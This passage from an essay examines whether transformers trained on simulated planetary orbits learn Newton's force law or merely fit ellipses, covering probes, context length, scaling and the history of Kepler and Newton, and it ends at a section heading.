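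A network can learn the path without reliably learning the timing. In *Physics 2 -- Transformers fail to maintain physical cosistency for circular motion*, Liu trained transformers on points moving around a circle at constant speed, using bins as in the 2025 experiment. Given 10 positions and made to generate 90 more, the networks that were large enough followed the correct motion at first, but later jumped from place to place while staying roughly on the circle. Liu suspects they had learned that the radius is constant but could not keep up the motion. Some of the jumping may have a simpler cause, since the training sequences had only 50 positions and the generated ones ran to 100.

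### Why two positions lead to the force

The link between a short context and the force follows from a short calculation. Over a small time step $\Delta t$, the planet's next and previous positions are approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{n+1} \approx \mathbf{r}_n + \mathbf{v}_n\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}_n\Delta t^2, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{n-1} \approx \mathbf{r}_n - \mathbf{v}_n\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}_n\Delta t^2$$

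where $\mathbf{v}_n$ is the velocity and $\mathbf{a}_n$ the acceleration. Adding the two equations removes the velocity. If one then inserts Newton's law for the acceleration, the result is

$$\mathbf{r}_{n+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_n - \mathbf{r}_{n-1} - GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_n}{|\mathbf{r}_n|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star.

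For example, suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The gravity term subtracts 0.04 from $x$, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987), so the gravity term reduces the error from 0.04 to about 0.0001.

To predict accurately, a network that has only these two positions must therefore compute something very close to the acceleration. It has no earlier positions to fit a curve to, and the straight-line part is easy to learn, which leaves only the gravity term.

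The same equation also explains why a linear probe would find the force. The network's output, the predicted $\mathbf{r}_{n+1}$, is a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer. If that layer also retains the two input positions in a form that a weighted sum can recover, then so is

$$\frac{\mathbf{r}_{n+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_n + \mathbf{r}_{n-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

which is approximately the acceleration. Any accurate two-position network of this kind would pass the probe for the force components, whatever it computes in the earlier layers. Dividing by $\Delta t^2$ multiplies errors by 25, so the predictions would have to be accurate to about 0.002 to give a typical force error of 0.05.

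This shortcut probably doesn't account for the whole result. The magnitude of the force isn't a weighted sum of its components, yet Liu and colleagues could read it just as well. The equation also breaks down close to the star. On an orbit with $a = 0.5$ and $e = 0.8$, the planet moves from $x = 0.1$ at perihelion to $x = -0.29$ one step later, but the equation puts it at $x = -3.5$. The second difference at perihelion implies an acceleration of 19, while the true value is 100. If the probe's test data included such passages, a score of 0.999 means the activations followed the force more closely than the shortcut could.

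In about 15 percent of the orbits, the planet comes so close to the star that the gravity term is larger than the planet's distance from the star. To predict these close approaches correctly, a network has to do more than a single Newtonian step. It could divide the step into smaller ones, or it could compute the ellipse through both positions, which would be a Keplerian method with a context of only two positions.

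### An untrained network as a control

Because $GM$ is the same in every sequence, the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's position, which is one of the network's inputs. Even a network with random parameters turns its inputs into hundreds of nonlinear functions, and a weighted sum of these can approximate many others. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network would show how much of the score does not depend on training. Liu and colleagues do not report this control. They note that untrained embeddings of bins score close to zero, but an untrained network that receives coordinates differs because it has the position from the start.

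The networks with a context of 100 are a partial substitute for an untrained network. They receive the same current position but reach only 0.9, so the rise to 0.999 probably reflects something the two-position networks learned. The 0.9 itself is harder to interpret without an untrained network's score. The long-context networks would have learned nothing about the force if an untrained network also scored 0.9, but a good deal if it scored 0.3.

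A long-context network has some reason to learn a method for short records as well as one for long records. Training compares every prediction in a sequence with the true position, including the third position, which the network has to predict from just the first two. Scoring the start and end of the sequences separately would show whether it switches from one method to the other.

### Which noise level the experiment used

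The preprint reports which noise level works best for long forecasts, but not which level was used in the context-length experiment. The ICML abstract describes the short context as an addition to networks that already have smooth coordinates and stability, which suggests that those networks were trained with noise.

At a noise level of $\sigma = 0.1$, two positions give little information about gravity. A straight line through them misses the next position by about 0.22 along each axis, while the gravity term at distance 1 is only 0.04. The noise contributes about 0.1 to the squared error that training minimises, and ignoring gravity would add only 0.0016. The network could still learn the gravity term from many examples, because the noise averages out over them, but this would reduce the error only slightly.

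Noise of this size would also prevent the probe from scoring 0.999 if it read activations from the noisy positions. At distance 1, an outward shift of 0.1 lowers the calculated force by 17 percent, and the effect is far greater closer to the star. So either the team fitted the probe to activations from exact positions, or the noise in this experiment was much weaker than 0.1.

The noise level also matters for the Keplerian result. With exact positions and a fixed $GM$, the last two positions determine the next one, and the other 98 add no information. With noisy positions, the older ones help because fitting all the positions averages out most of the noise. The noise could therefore be the reason a long-context network encodes an ellipse. Repeating the experiment at several noise levels, including zero, would separate the effect of noise from that of context length.

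### Stars of different mass

Two positions are enough to predict the next one only because all the planets orbit the same star. Suppose two planets at distance 1 have the same last two positions, but one orbits a star with $GM = 1$ and the other a star with $GM = 4$. The gravity term is 0.04 for the first planet and 0.16 for the second, so their next positions differ by 0.12, which is more than half of each planet's step. The last two positions don't determine which star a planet orbits, so a network with a context of 2 can at best predict a position in between.

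With a third position, the network can work out the star's mass from the last bend in the path:

$$GM \approx \frac{|\mathbf{r}_n - 2\mathbf{r}_{n-1} + \mathbf{r}_{n-2}|\;|\mathbf{r}_{n-1}|^2}{\Delta t^2}$$

It can then use this value for the next step. Three is the minimum, and it works only if the positions are accurate.

The rounded positions in the 2025 data are not accurate enough for that. A network would need a much longer record, and Liu and colleagues found ellipses when the record was long. In systems with several planets, the last two observations belong to different planets. Cutting the context of the 2025 network to two observations would therefore make it worse at predicting orbits without making it Newtonian. Liu and colleagues mention the single time step as a limitation of their study, but they do not mention the single star.

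Because the star is fixed, neither of the masses in Newton's law plays a part in this dataset, so the probe can only test how force depends on distance.

### How much a two-position context gives away

Liu and colleagues call the short context a minimal assumption that nature follows simple local rules instead of depending on a long history. In its favour, the assumption involves no force, inverse-square law or mass, and it applies equally to a pendulum or a thrown ball. Liu and colleagues also never show their networks a force during training, whereas other methods supply far more physics. Lemos and colleagues gave each body an adjustable mass and made the bodies interact. Christou and colleagues added outputs for the force, energy and angular momentum to a next-token network and trained them on the true values, with the masses included.

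Even so, the assumption of two positions depends on knowing the physics, because the number comes from Newton's equation of motion being second-order, which means that it sets the acceleration and leaves the position and velocity free. Someone who did not know this would have to try several context lengths and choose between them, most obviously by the accuracy of their predictions. That would have selected the Keplerian network, because the longest contexts gave the most accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues recognised the two-position network as the Newtonian one because they already knew which force to look for.

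The dataset narrows the choice further. With a context of two positions, a fixed star and a constant time step, the only unknown is how the acceleration depends on the planet's position. A network that works this out without being told has still learned something from the data, but the problem is much easier than finding the law from a long record when the stars' masses are unknown.

In the lay summary of the ICML version, Liu and colleagues more cautiously assume that recent events should matter more than distant ones. The published experiment goes further and removes the distant events altogether. It is unknown whether a preference for recent positions would also lead the network to compute the force. Liu argues in the blog post that a hard limit is undesirable in practice, for example in video generation, where content must stay consistent for a long time. He suggests encouraging some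 of the attention heads, the parallel units that perform attention, to use only the recent past. He also suggests training on more varied tasks, because continuing an ellipse works for a single planet but fails for chaotic motion.

A network with a long context is also less likely to use the two-position step because attention is poorly suited to it. An attention head gives earlier items positive weights that add up to 1, so its result is a weighted average. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes attention this way in an earlier model of an oscillating spring.

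An average of past positions cannot give a moving planet's next position, because the average always lies between the past positions and the next position lies beyond them. The straight-line part of the step, $2x_n - x_{n-1}$, gives $x_{n-1}$ a negative weight.

Liu, in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, tested this on a network with one attention head and no other layers. The network learned to approximate the step, with a mean squared error of about 0.001, by varying its attention weights with the positions. Liu suspects that larger transformers also only approximate the step. The obstacle is less serious with two heads, because one can copy the current position and double it while the other copies the previous position and reverses its sign. The two-position networks evidently overcome the obstacle, since they encode the force so precisely.

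### Whether the networks use what they encode

Researchers can test whether the networks use the force or the ellipse to predict by changing the encoded quantity inside the network and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly. Liu and colleagues report no such interventions. They have published their code, but no independent group seems to have repeated the context-length experiment.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, set four criteria for claiming that a network uses a quantity. The quantity must be readable from the activations, networks that encode it better should predict better, it should account for most of the variation in some part of the activations, and changing it should change the output predictably. They first tried these criteria on 25 small transformers that had to infer $w$ from examples of $y = wx$. When they changed the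 encoded $w$ to 0.5, 4 of the networks behaved as if $w$ were 0.5, 5 did so partly, and 16 did not. Many of the larger networks encoded $w$ well, so a good probe score alone would have been a poor guide to whether a network used $w$.

The team then turned to the harmonic oscillator, an idealised weight on a spring. The networks received up to 65 pairs of position and velocity, and the frequency $\omega_0$ differed between sequences. From their criteria, Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the networks use the matrix exponential, which carries the present state exactly one step forward:

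$$x_{n+1} = x_n\cos(\omega_0\Delta t) + \frac{v_n}{\omega_0}\sin(\omega_0\Delta t)$$

with a similar equation for the velocity. The network needs the record to find the frequency, but then takes a local step. A long context therefore doesn't have to lead to curve fitting. The comparison with orbits is imperfect, because these networks received the velocities directly. The team also compared only step-by-step methods with one another. It left out the oscillator's counterpart to Kepler's method, which is to fit a sine curve to the whole record, because it considered this unlikely for a transformer.

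Another result bears directly on the ellipse. *The Objective Decides* (2026) tests whether networks that predict motion use conserved quantities, and its systems include a planet under an inverse-square force. The method takes pairs of states and swaps the encoded quantity between them. For energy and angular momentum, the swap had no effect on the predicted next state, although a probe could read both. The size and shape of an ellipse are conserved quantities of the same kind. With energy $E$ and angular momentum $L$ per unit of mass,

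$$a = -\frac{GM}{2E}, \qquad b = L\sqrt{\frac{a}{GM}}$$

A network could therefore encode $a$ and $b$ almost perfectly and still predict without using them. But $a$ and $b$ are more useful to a long-context network trained on noisy positions than to one given the exact present state, so the result may not hold for the long-context network.

The corresponding interventions on the networks of Liu and colleagues would be easy to score. Doubling the encoded force in a two-position network for a planet at distance 1 should move the predicted position another 0.04 towards the star. Rotating the encoded Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector in a 100-position network by 10 degrees should make the forecast follow an ellipse turned by the same angle.

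## Whether more data or a larger model would help

Liu and colleagues got a network to encode the force by shortening its context rather than by scaling up, the more usual remedy in machine learning. For the orbital network, scaling up could mean training on more orbits of the same kind, adding parameters, changing the number of bins, or adding other kinds of motion. Only the last would train the network on paths that an ellipse can't describe.

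### How well the network learned its coordinates

A network that receives coordinates as bins has to learn where the bins are before it can calculate a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The probe recovered the $x$ and $y$ coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, even though the network had been trained on 20 billion tokens.

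An $R^2$ of 0.86 leaves a large error. Coordinates spread evenly from −50 to 50 AU have a standard deviation of 28.9 AU, and the typical error is 0.37 times that, or about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun (9.5 AU). When the team drew a circular orbit using the learned coordinates, the circle broke up into four clouds, one per quadrant, with little order inside each.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker for the law of gravitation because the force depends on distance, but that seems too strong. The same network seems to predict the next position to within about half a bin, which it could hardly do without some information about which bins are neighbours. The order of the bins may lie along a curve that no single weighted sum can follow, as the team concedes, and the later layers can also combine coordinates in ways the embeddings don't show.

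The map probably matters more for fine-tuning. If neighbouring bins have similar embeddings, what the network learns from one labelled point carries over to nearby points. Otherwise, the network can learn little about the rest of the orbit from a handful of labels.

### A scaling law from sine waves

To find out what improves the map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head, on sine waves of varying height, frequency and starting point. Each wave has 100 points, and each point is one token. For $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the probe's results followed

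$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

More data improves the map, but finer bins make it worse. A network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as many tokens to learn an equally good map.

Applied to the 7,000 bins of the 2025 network, the formula gives the number of tokens needed for an $R^2$ of 0.99:

$$D \approx \left(\frac{0.52 \times 7000^{1.33}}{0.01}\right)^{1/1.15} \approx 870{,}000$$

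With 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a $1-R^2$ of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value is 0.14. The formula predicts that a network would reach 0.14 after only 88,000 tokens.

The formula fails here because it is applied far outside the range of data used to fit it. The team fitted it to runs with 64 to 1,024 bins and 6,400 to 102,400 tokens, so the 2025 training set is almost 200,000 times larger than the largest in the fit. A power law also has no floor, so it predicts that the map will keep improving at the same rate forever. In the team's larger runs, progress slowed markedly towards 100 million tokens but did not stop. According to the paper's appendix, networks with 7,000 bins were still improving between one million and 100 million tokens, while those with 128 bins had mostly levelled off.

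The tasks differ too. A sine wave has one coordinate and a fixed time step, while a sequence in the 2025 data has two coordinates, up to ten planets and one of two possible time steps. Each sine-wave score is also the best that network reached during training.

Part of the advantage of using few bins may come from the probe itself. Each embedding in these runs had 32 numbers, and the team scored the probe on the same bins they had fitted it to. Even with random embeddings, the probe's 32 adjustable weights would give an $R^2$ of about 0.5 with 64 bins, but only 0.03 with 1,024. This effect could account for about 0.2 of the exponent of 1.33.

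The formula therefore does not show how many more orbits the 2025 network would need. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the network's poor map, since the average bin occurs more than a million times in the training set. More likely, the map is poor because training rewards correct probabilities for the next bin, which a network can produce without arranging its embeddings along a line.

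Liu and colleagues found that reducing the number of bins improved the map most, but coarse bins hide the acceleration. If the 2025 grid had 128 bins per axis, each would be 0.78 AU wide, and Earth's orbit would span about three bins. Jupiter's second difference at half-yearly steps would shrink from 26 bins to half a bin. In the team's tests on orbits, an intermediate number of bins gave the best forecasts, and that number rose with the amount of data.

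Continuous coordinates avoid this trade-off, but the networks that received them with a context of 100 positions still encoded the force only roughly. Representing positions well is therefore not enough for a network to encode the force accurately.

### More parameters

On the sine waves, making the embeddings longer than about 8 numbers helped little. With 7,000 bins, embeddings of 768 numbers did no better than embeddings of 32, and possibly slightly worse. The width of the 2025 network's embeddings therefore probably doesn't limit its map.

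Depth is a separate question, because extra layers could let a network divide one prediction into several small Newtonian steps, which would help with planets on tight orbits. But nobody seems to have trained a series of larger transformers on the 2025 orbits and tested their force predictions. The language models that Vafa and colleagues tried were trained on far more varied data and still predicted forces poorly, though the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

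Researchers have done more scaling experiments on models that generate video. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained such models on simulations of objects moving and colliding in two dimensions. The models generalised perfectly to new videos of the kind they had trained on, and improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, but failed outside the range of the training data. Kang and colleagues report that the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule, and that similarity in colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape. They conclude that scaling alone is not enough for such models to discover physical laws.

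Larger commercial-scale video models do better than smaller ones on some physical relations but not others. The benchmark *Principia* (2026) scores generated videos on whether they obey simple physical relations. The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-2.5 scored 0.24 higher on friction than the 2-billion-parameter version, but 0.01 lower on gravity. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 scored 0.32 higher on gravity than the 5-billion-parameter version. In both families, the larger model scored slightly lower on momentum.

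These results are only indirect evidence about orbits. The video models that failed made wrong predictions, whereas the orbital network predicted well but failed when asked for a different quantity. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) also cautions that a model that produces a wrong video may still have learned the law.

### Why more orbits would still favour ellipses

As long as an ellipse is enough to predict every orbit, next-token training does not require a network to compute a force, even if the network has a perfect map and plenty of layers. Training on more orbits of the same kind would not change that.

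Liu and colleagues found that their networks predicted better with a longer context, and that the long-context networks were the ones that encoded the ellipse. This suggests that more data or a larger model may not lead a network to Newton's force law. If fitting an ellipse gives the lower error, further training on the same objective will favor it, and scale would make the network better at fitting ellipses.

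This argument is much weaker against a Newtonian network that uses the whole record instead of the last two positions. Such a network could predict as well as one that fits ellipses, so the training loss would not favor either. Which method the model learns would depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the course of training. There is therefore no good reason to expect a model to learn the force law just from more orbits, but nobody has shown that it can't.

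Changing the training objective can help without any extra data. Christou and colleagues pre-trained several networks on the same 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The network pre-trained on ordinary next-token prediction averaged 0.337. Another network predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and during pre-training it also predicted how its own activations for that planet would change from one moment to the next. It averaged 0.544, although it saw no forces or masses in pre-training.

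Both scores are still poor. A force that always pointed 57 degrees off target would score about 0.54. The comparison rests on a single pre-training run for each network. Measuring how performance changes with the amount of training data would bear most directly on the question of scale, but Christou and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

### Data that an ellipse cannot fit

Richer data might help because fitting an ellipse would no longer predict the motion as well as computing forces does. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the underlying mechanism to predict motion far outside its training data. If so, training on motion that ellipses can't describe should directly favor learning the mechanism.

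Adding only the attraction between planets to the 2025 simulation would do very little. In half a year, a neighbour of 0.001 solar masses, the heaviest in the data, would pull a planet 5 AU away about 0.0002 AU off course. That is 0.014 bins, so the network would almost always predict the same bin as before. Over decades the deviations add up, but a network could account for most of them by fitting its ellipse to the recent part of the record.

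If the neighbour were a second star of half a solar mass, the shift would be 500 times as large, or about 7 bins in a single step. A network that continued the old ellipse would then get nearly every token wrong. The training data would need to include bodies heavy enough to make such a network's next prediction wrong.

Close encounters have a large effect too, but a brief one. If a planet passes 0.1 AU from a neighbour of 0.001 solar masses at a relative speed of 2 AU per year, its velocity changes by about 0.4 AU per year. Half a year later it is 0.2 AU, or 14 bins, from where it would have been on its old ellipse. It then follows a new ellipse, which the network can fit after a few more observations. Encounters are also rare, so they would contribute little to the average loss unless the experimenters included many of them.

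Another option is to vary the law of gravitation between systems. In 1873 Joseph Bertrand proved that only two central forces make every bounded orbit close on itself, the inverse-square force and a force proportional to distance, like that of a spring. If the force fell as distance to the power 2.1 instead of 2, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit would advance by almost 20 degrees per revolution. A network could learn the shapes of such orbits for a few powers, but with many force laws it might be easier to learn one procedure that uses the record to work out the acceleration at each distance and then applies it.

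Even then, the network might not learn a force formula. It could combine an ellipse with corrections, or learn separate rules for different situations. It would still need a long record to infer each system's masses and force law.

### What richer data have achieved so far

No one seems to have trained a general-purpose sequence model on the orbits of bodies that pull one another off their ellipses and then tested whether it had learned the force. Such data might lead a model to Newton's law, and so might data generated with varied force laws, but both ideas are conjectures.

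Two published experiments come close to testing the conjecture, but neither does. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on two bodies of similar mass, which attract each other, and still recovered a senseless force law. However, each body moves on an ellipse around their common centre of mass, so fitting ellipses was enough to predict the orbits. Christou and colleagues tested their networks on systems with several planets, which they built by combining independent orbits, so the planets did not interact. Adding planets still disrupted the predictions. The networks had trained only on single planets, so this result shows how poorly they handled an unfamiliar kind of sequence.

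Models with mechanics built in can learn from interacting bodies, as when Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from the real solar system. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) deals with a harder case, a force among three particles that is not the sum of forces between pairs. Its network learns an energy-like function, and the equations of mechanics turn it into accelerations. The accelerations were wrong by 1.1 percent over a slice of possible arrangements, most of it well covered by the training data.

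The error depended heavily on the choice of training examples. With the three particles at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, it was 0.8 percent for a network whose examples were concentrated around the important distances, and 125 percent for one whose examples were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Training on interacting bodies is therefore not enough to guarantee that a model learns the correct law, even if it already has the right equations of motion.

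For general-purpose models, the best evidence on variety in the training data comes from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) altered and combined 129 known systems, including the double pendulum, to produce about 20,000 new ones. They then built eight training sets with the same total number of time points, ranging from about 20,000 systems with one trajectory each to about 156 systems with 128 trajectories each. The more systems a model had trained on, the better it predicted systems it had never seen.

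*ChaosNexus* (2025) reports the same pattern for another model. More data from a fixed set of systems made hardly any difference to its predictions for new systems, while adding systems improved them substantially. If this carries over to orbits, another 10 million ellipses would help much less than a smaller number of systems with different dynamics.

A model can get better at forecasting new systems without learning a local rule like Newton's. Lai and colleagues found that most of their model's attention fell on distant parts of the record. A model that stepped the motion forward from its current state would put most of its attention on the most recent part. Some attention patterns resembled maps of when a system returns to an earlier state, and others resembled a decomposition into waves.

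This is evidence against the idea that variety alone produces Newtonian computation, but it is not decisive. The model reads the record in blocks of 16 points and predicts a whole stretch of the future at once, so a step-by-step rule is less useful to it than to a transformer that predicts one position at a time. The main experiments also did not test whether the model's activations contain the quantities that drive each system.

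*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that another study found compact physical variables in a transformer trained on simulations of partial differential equations, which describe things like flowing gas. Researchers could alter a recognisable physical phenomenon by changing the model's activations along a few directions. In the video models that the paper itself examined, information about motion was spread over many dimensions. The paper concludes that compact physical variables are not guaranteed and depend on the training data and objective. Its own tests do not isolate whether the models infer forces.

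An orbital version of the experiment by Lai and colleagues would be more informative than any of these. One could train the same transformer on three datasets with equal numbers of tokens: single planets, heavy bodies that attract one another, and systems with different force laws. One could then fine-tune each network on the same few force labels and change the encoded force to see whether the predicted path bends accordingly. This would show whether more varied training data leads the network to encode a force that it uses in its predictions.

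## How far the comparison with Kepler and Newton holds

Vafa and colleagues compare their experiment to the history of astronomy. In their account, Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted orbits almost perfectly, but he could not explain why planets followed them or apply them to other problems. Newton derived those patterns from his laws of motion, which he then applied to other subjects. Vafa and colleagues ask whether their transformer has made the same transition or is "merely a good sequence model". They see a similar progression in biology, where animal breeders noticed patterns in offspring long before Mendel had a theory of inheritance. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a popular article about the experiment, simplifies the comparison further by crediting Kepler with the "what" and Newton with the "why".

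Newton's theory covers much more than Kepler's laws, as the comparison implies. Part of the step from Kepler's laws to Newton's theory takes only a few lines of algebra, but the rest required evidence that planetary orbits don't contain. The comparison obscures this difference by presenting the whole step as a single move from prediction to explanation.

### From the third law to an inverse-square acceleration

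For circular orbits, the inverse-square rule follows from Kepler's third law and the geometry of the circle. A planet on a circle of radius $r$ with period $T$ moves at speed $v = 2\pi r/T$. If nothing acted on it for a short time $t$, it would travel a distance $vt$ in a straight line, and by Pythagoras's theorem it would end up too far from the Sun by

$$\sqrt{r^2 + v^2t^2} - r \approx \frac{v^2t^2}{2r}$$

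To stay on the circle, the planet has to fall by this distance towards the Sun. An acceleration $A$ produces a fall of $\tfrac{1}{2}At^2$, so

$$A = \frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2}$$

Kepler's third law states that $T^2 = k\,r^3$, with the same constant $k$ for every planet of the Sun. Substituting it gives

$$A = \frac{4\pi^2}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. Its acceleration is therefore $5.2/11.86^2$, or $1/27$, of the Earth's, and 27 is the square of 5.2.

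Others besides Newton could do this. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens published the theory of circular motion in 1673, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* traces the inverse-square idea to combining his result with Kepler's third law. The harder question was what path a planet follows if its distance from the Sun varies. Robert Hooke put this question to Newton in 1679, and Edmond Halley asked it again in 1684. Newton answered that November, in a nine-page tract, that the path is an ellipse, or a parabola or hyperbola if the body moves fast enough.

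### What Newton proved about areas and ellipses

Newton expanded the tract into the *Principia*, published in 1687. Book 1 begins with the area law. Suppose a planet moves in short steps of equal duration and gets a brief tug towards the Sun after each one. Without the tug, it would cover the same distance again along the same line. The line from the Sun would then sweep out two triangles with equal bases and the same height, so their areas would be equal. The tug shifts the planet's next position parallel to the line that joins the planet to the Sun when the tug occurs. That line is one side of the second triangle, so the shift doesn't change the triangle's area. As the steps get shorter, the path approaches a smooth curve and the areas stay equal.

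This argument doesn't depend on the strength of the tug, so the area law holds for any force that points at the Sun. Newton also proved the converse, that if a planet sweeps out equal areas around the Sun, the force on it must point at the Sun. So Kepler's second law already determines the direction of the force arrows that the 2025 network failed to predict.

The shape of the orbit then fixes how the force varies with distance. If a planet moves on an ellipse and the force points at one focus, the force must vary as the inverse square of the distance from that focus. If the force points at the centre of the ellipse instead, it must grow in proportion to the distance from the centre, like the pull of a spring.

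Newton did not rest his case on the ellipse, however, because the known orbits were too nearly circular. Mercury's ellipse is only 2 percent narrower than it is long, and that of Mars only 0.4 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an orbit can be very close to such an ellipse without the force being close to an inverse square. Newton relied on the third law and on the observation that the planets' orbits do not turn. For a nearly circular orbit under a force proportional to $r^n$, he showed that

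$$n = \left(\frac{360}{\varphi}\right)^2 - 3$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle in degrees from one closest approach to the next. If the planet comes closest at the same place every time, $\varphi$ is 360 and $n$ is exactly −2. The Moon's closest point moves forward by about 3 degrees per revolution, which gives an exponent of −2.016. Newton attributed the small difference to the Sun's pull on the Moon. The formula is a sensitive test because even a slight turning of the orbit becomes visible after many revolutions.

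The simulated orbits in the 2025 data keep a fixed orientation, so someone who knew these theorems could also infer the inverse-square acceleration from those orbits. Given Kepler's laws and the idea of acceleration, this part of the step from Kepler to Newton takes a few pages of mathematics.

### From accelerations to a force between masses

Kepler's laws are enough to derive the planets' accelerations, and Newton does not use mass in the first ten sections of Book 1 of the *Principia*. To conclude that a force acts between any two masses, he also needed his laws of motion and observations of things other than planets.

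Newton's first law is that a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it. The second law relates the force to the change in motion, and the third is that when one body acts on another, the other acts back with equal strength. The formula "force equals mass times acceleration" does not appear in any edition of the *Principia*. Newton measured a change in motion by how far a body ends up from where it would have been without the force, as in the derivation for the circle.

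Newton used the Moon to connect the planets to falling bodies on the Earth. In modern figures, the Moon is 384,400 kilometres away, or about 60 times the Earth's radius, and takes 27.3 days to go round. Its acceleration is therefore 0.0027 metres per second squared. A stone near the ground accelerates at 9.8, which is about 3,600 times as much, or 60 squared. The force holding the Moon in its orbit is thus as strong as ordinary gravity would be at that distance if it weakened with the square of the distance. Newton could make this comparison because Huygens had used pendulums to measure gravity at the Earth's surface to four significant figures.

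Newton also got the first mass in the formula from falling bodies. Heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, and he found that a pendulum's period doesn't depend on what its bob is made of. The force on a body must therefore be proportional to its mass. By the third law of motion, the body pulls back on the Earth equally hard, and by the same reasoning, that pull is proportional to the Earth's mass. Together with the inverse square, this gives a force proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$.

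Huygens accepted the result about the Moon but not this last step. He saw no reason why the Earth and the Moon should attract each other. If some unseen medium pushed the Moon towards the Earth, the reaction could act on the medium and not on the Earth. Orbits around a practically motionless body can't show which of the two it acts on.

The moons of other planets showed that the Sun is not the only centre of attraction. Jupiter's moons obey the third law among themselves, but with a different constant from the Sun's planets. Callisto orbits at 0.0126 AU in 16.7 days, so its $a^3/T^2$ is about 0.00096 in units of AU and years, compared with 1 for the Sun's planets. In Newton's theory, this means that Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

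Newton used comets to extend the law to the space between the planets, which they cross on long and often steeply inclined paths. In the third edition of the *Principia* (1726), his calculated positions for the comet of 1723 were within one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) of the observed ones. But his theory accounted for only about half of the turning of the Moon's orbit. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut resolved that discrepancy two decades after Newton's death.

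The 2025 network's training data contain no moons, falling stones or comets passing through a planetary system. They include the kind of evidence that supports an inverse-square acceleration, but hardly any of the further evidence that supports universal gravitation.

### Duhem's objection

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem objected that Newton could not have deduced universal gravitation from Kepler's laws, because it contradicts them. A valid deduction from true premises can't reach a conclusion that makes those premises false. If every mass attracts every other, the planets also pull on one another, so their orbits are not exact ellipses and turn slowly, and the line from the Sun to a planet does not sweep out quite equal areas in equal times.

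Newton knew about the conflict, and wrote in a revision of his 1684 tract that the planets "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Duhem by reading Newton's argument as approximate throughout. Observations show that Kepler's laws hold very nearly, and Newton had proved that the force must then be very nearly inverse-square. He went beyond what he had deduced when he treated the law of gravitation as exact. His justification is that the exact law identifies the conditions under which the area law would hold exactly and the orbits would not rotate, which are that the Sun is at rest and the planets do not act on one another.

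The logic of this answer seems right to me, but accepting it means giving up the idea that Newton simply extracted his law from Kepler's.

The planets' deviations from Kepler's laws became the best evidence for Newton's theory of gravity. In the eighteenth century, astronomers calculated how far the planets' gravity should pull one another off their ellipses, and their success ended the remaining opposition to the theory.

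Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so their simulated solar systems meet the ideal conditions exactly. In these systems Kepler's laws are strictly true and universal gravitation is false, because planets attract at most their star. A perfect scientist with only these data would have no reason to believe that all masses attract one another. The force tests are still fair in this respect, because they cover only the force between a planet and its star.

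### Kepler's search for causes

Kepler looked for physical causes as well as curves that fit the data. The full title of his 1609 book includes the words *New Astronomy Based upon Causes or Celestial Physics*. Gingerich (2019) writes that Kepler was "focused on physical causes", unlike his teacher Michael Maestlin and his other professors. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) treats the three laws as parts of a much broader search for cosmic harmonies and a physics of the heavens.

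Kepler's physics was mostly wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* (2011), he believed that matter tends to come to rest, so something has to keep the planets moving. He thought the rotating Sun sends out a power that sweeps them around and weakens with distance. He also thought the planets behave like magnets, which the Sun attracts on one part of the orbit and repels on another, turning the circle into an ellipse. These ideas still helped him. He found the area law first, while working out how the Sun's power should affect a planet's speed, and the ellipse afterwards. McMullin (1998), in *Kepler, Johannes (1571–1630)*, credits him with the idea of forces between Sun and planet that depend on distance, which led toward Newton's theory.

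Newton declined to say what causes gravity. "I do not feign hypotheses," he wrote in the second edition of the *Principia*, and Huygens called Newton's principle of attraction absurd because it involved no contact between bodies. So in one sense, Kepler offered a "why" that Newton did not. Duhem would have rejected this contrast, since he held that physical theories represent and classify phenomena without explaining them. On his view, Newton's theory is still better than Kepler's, because it covers the Moon, the tides and comets as well as the planets.

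### Two meanings of "Kepler-level"

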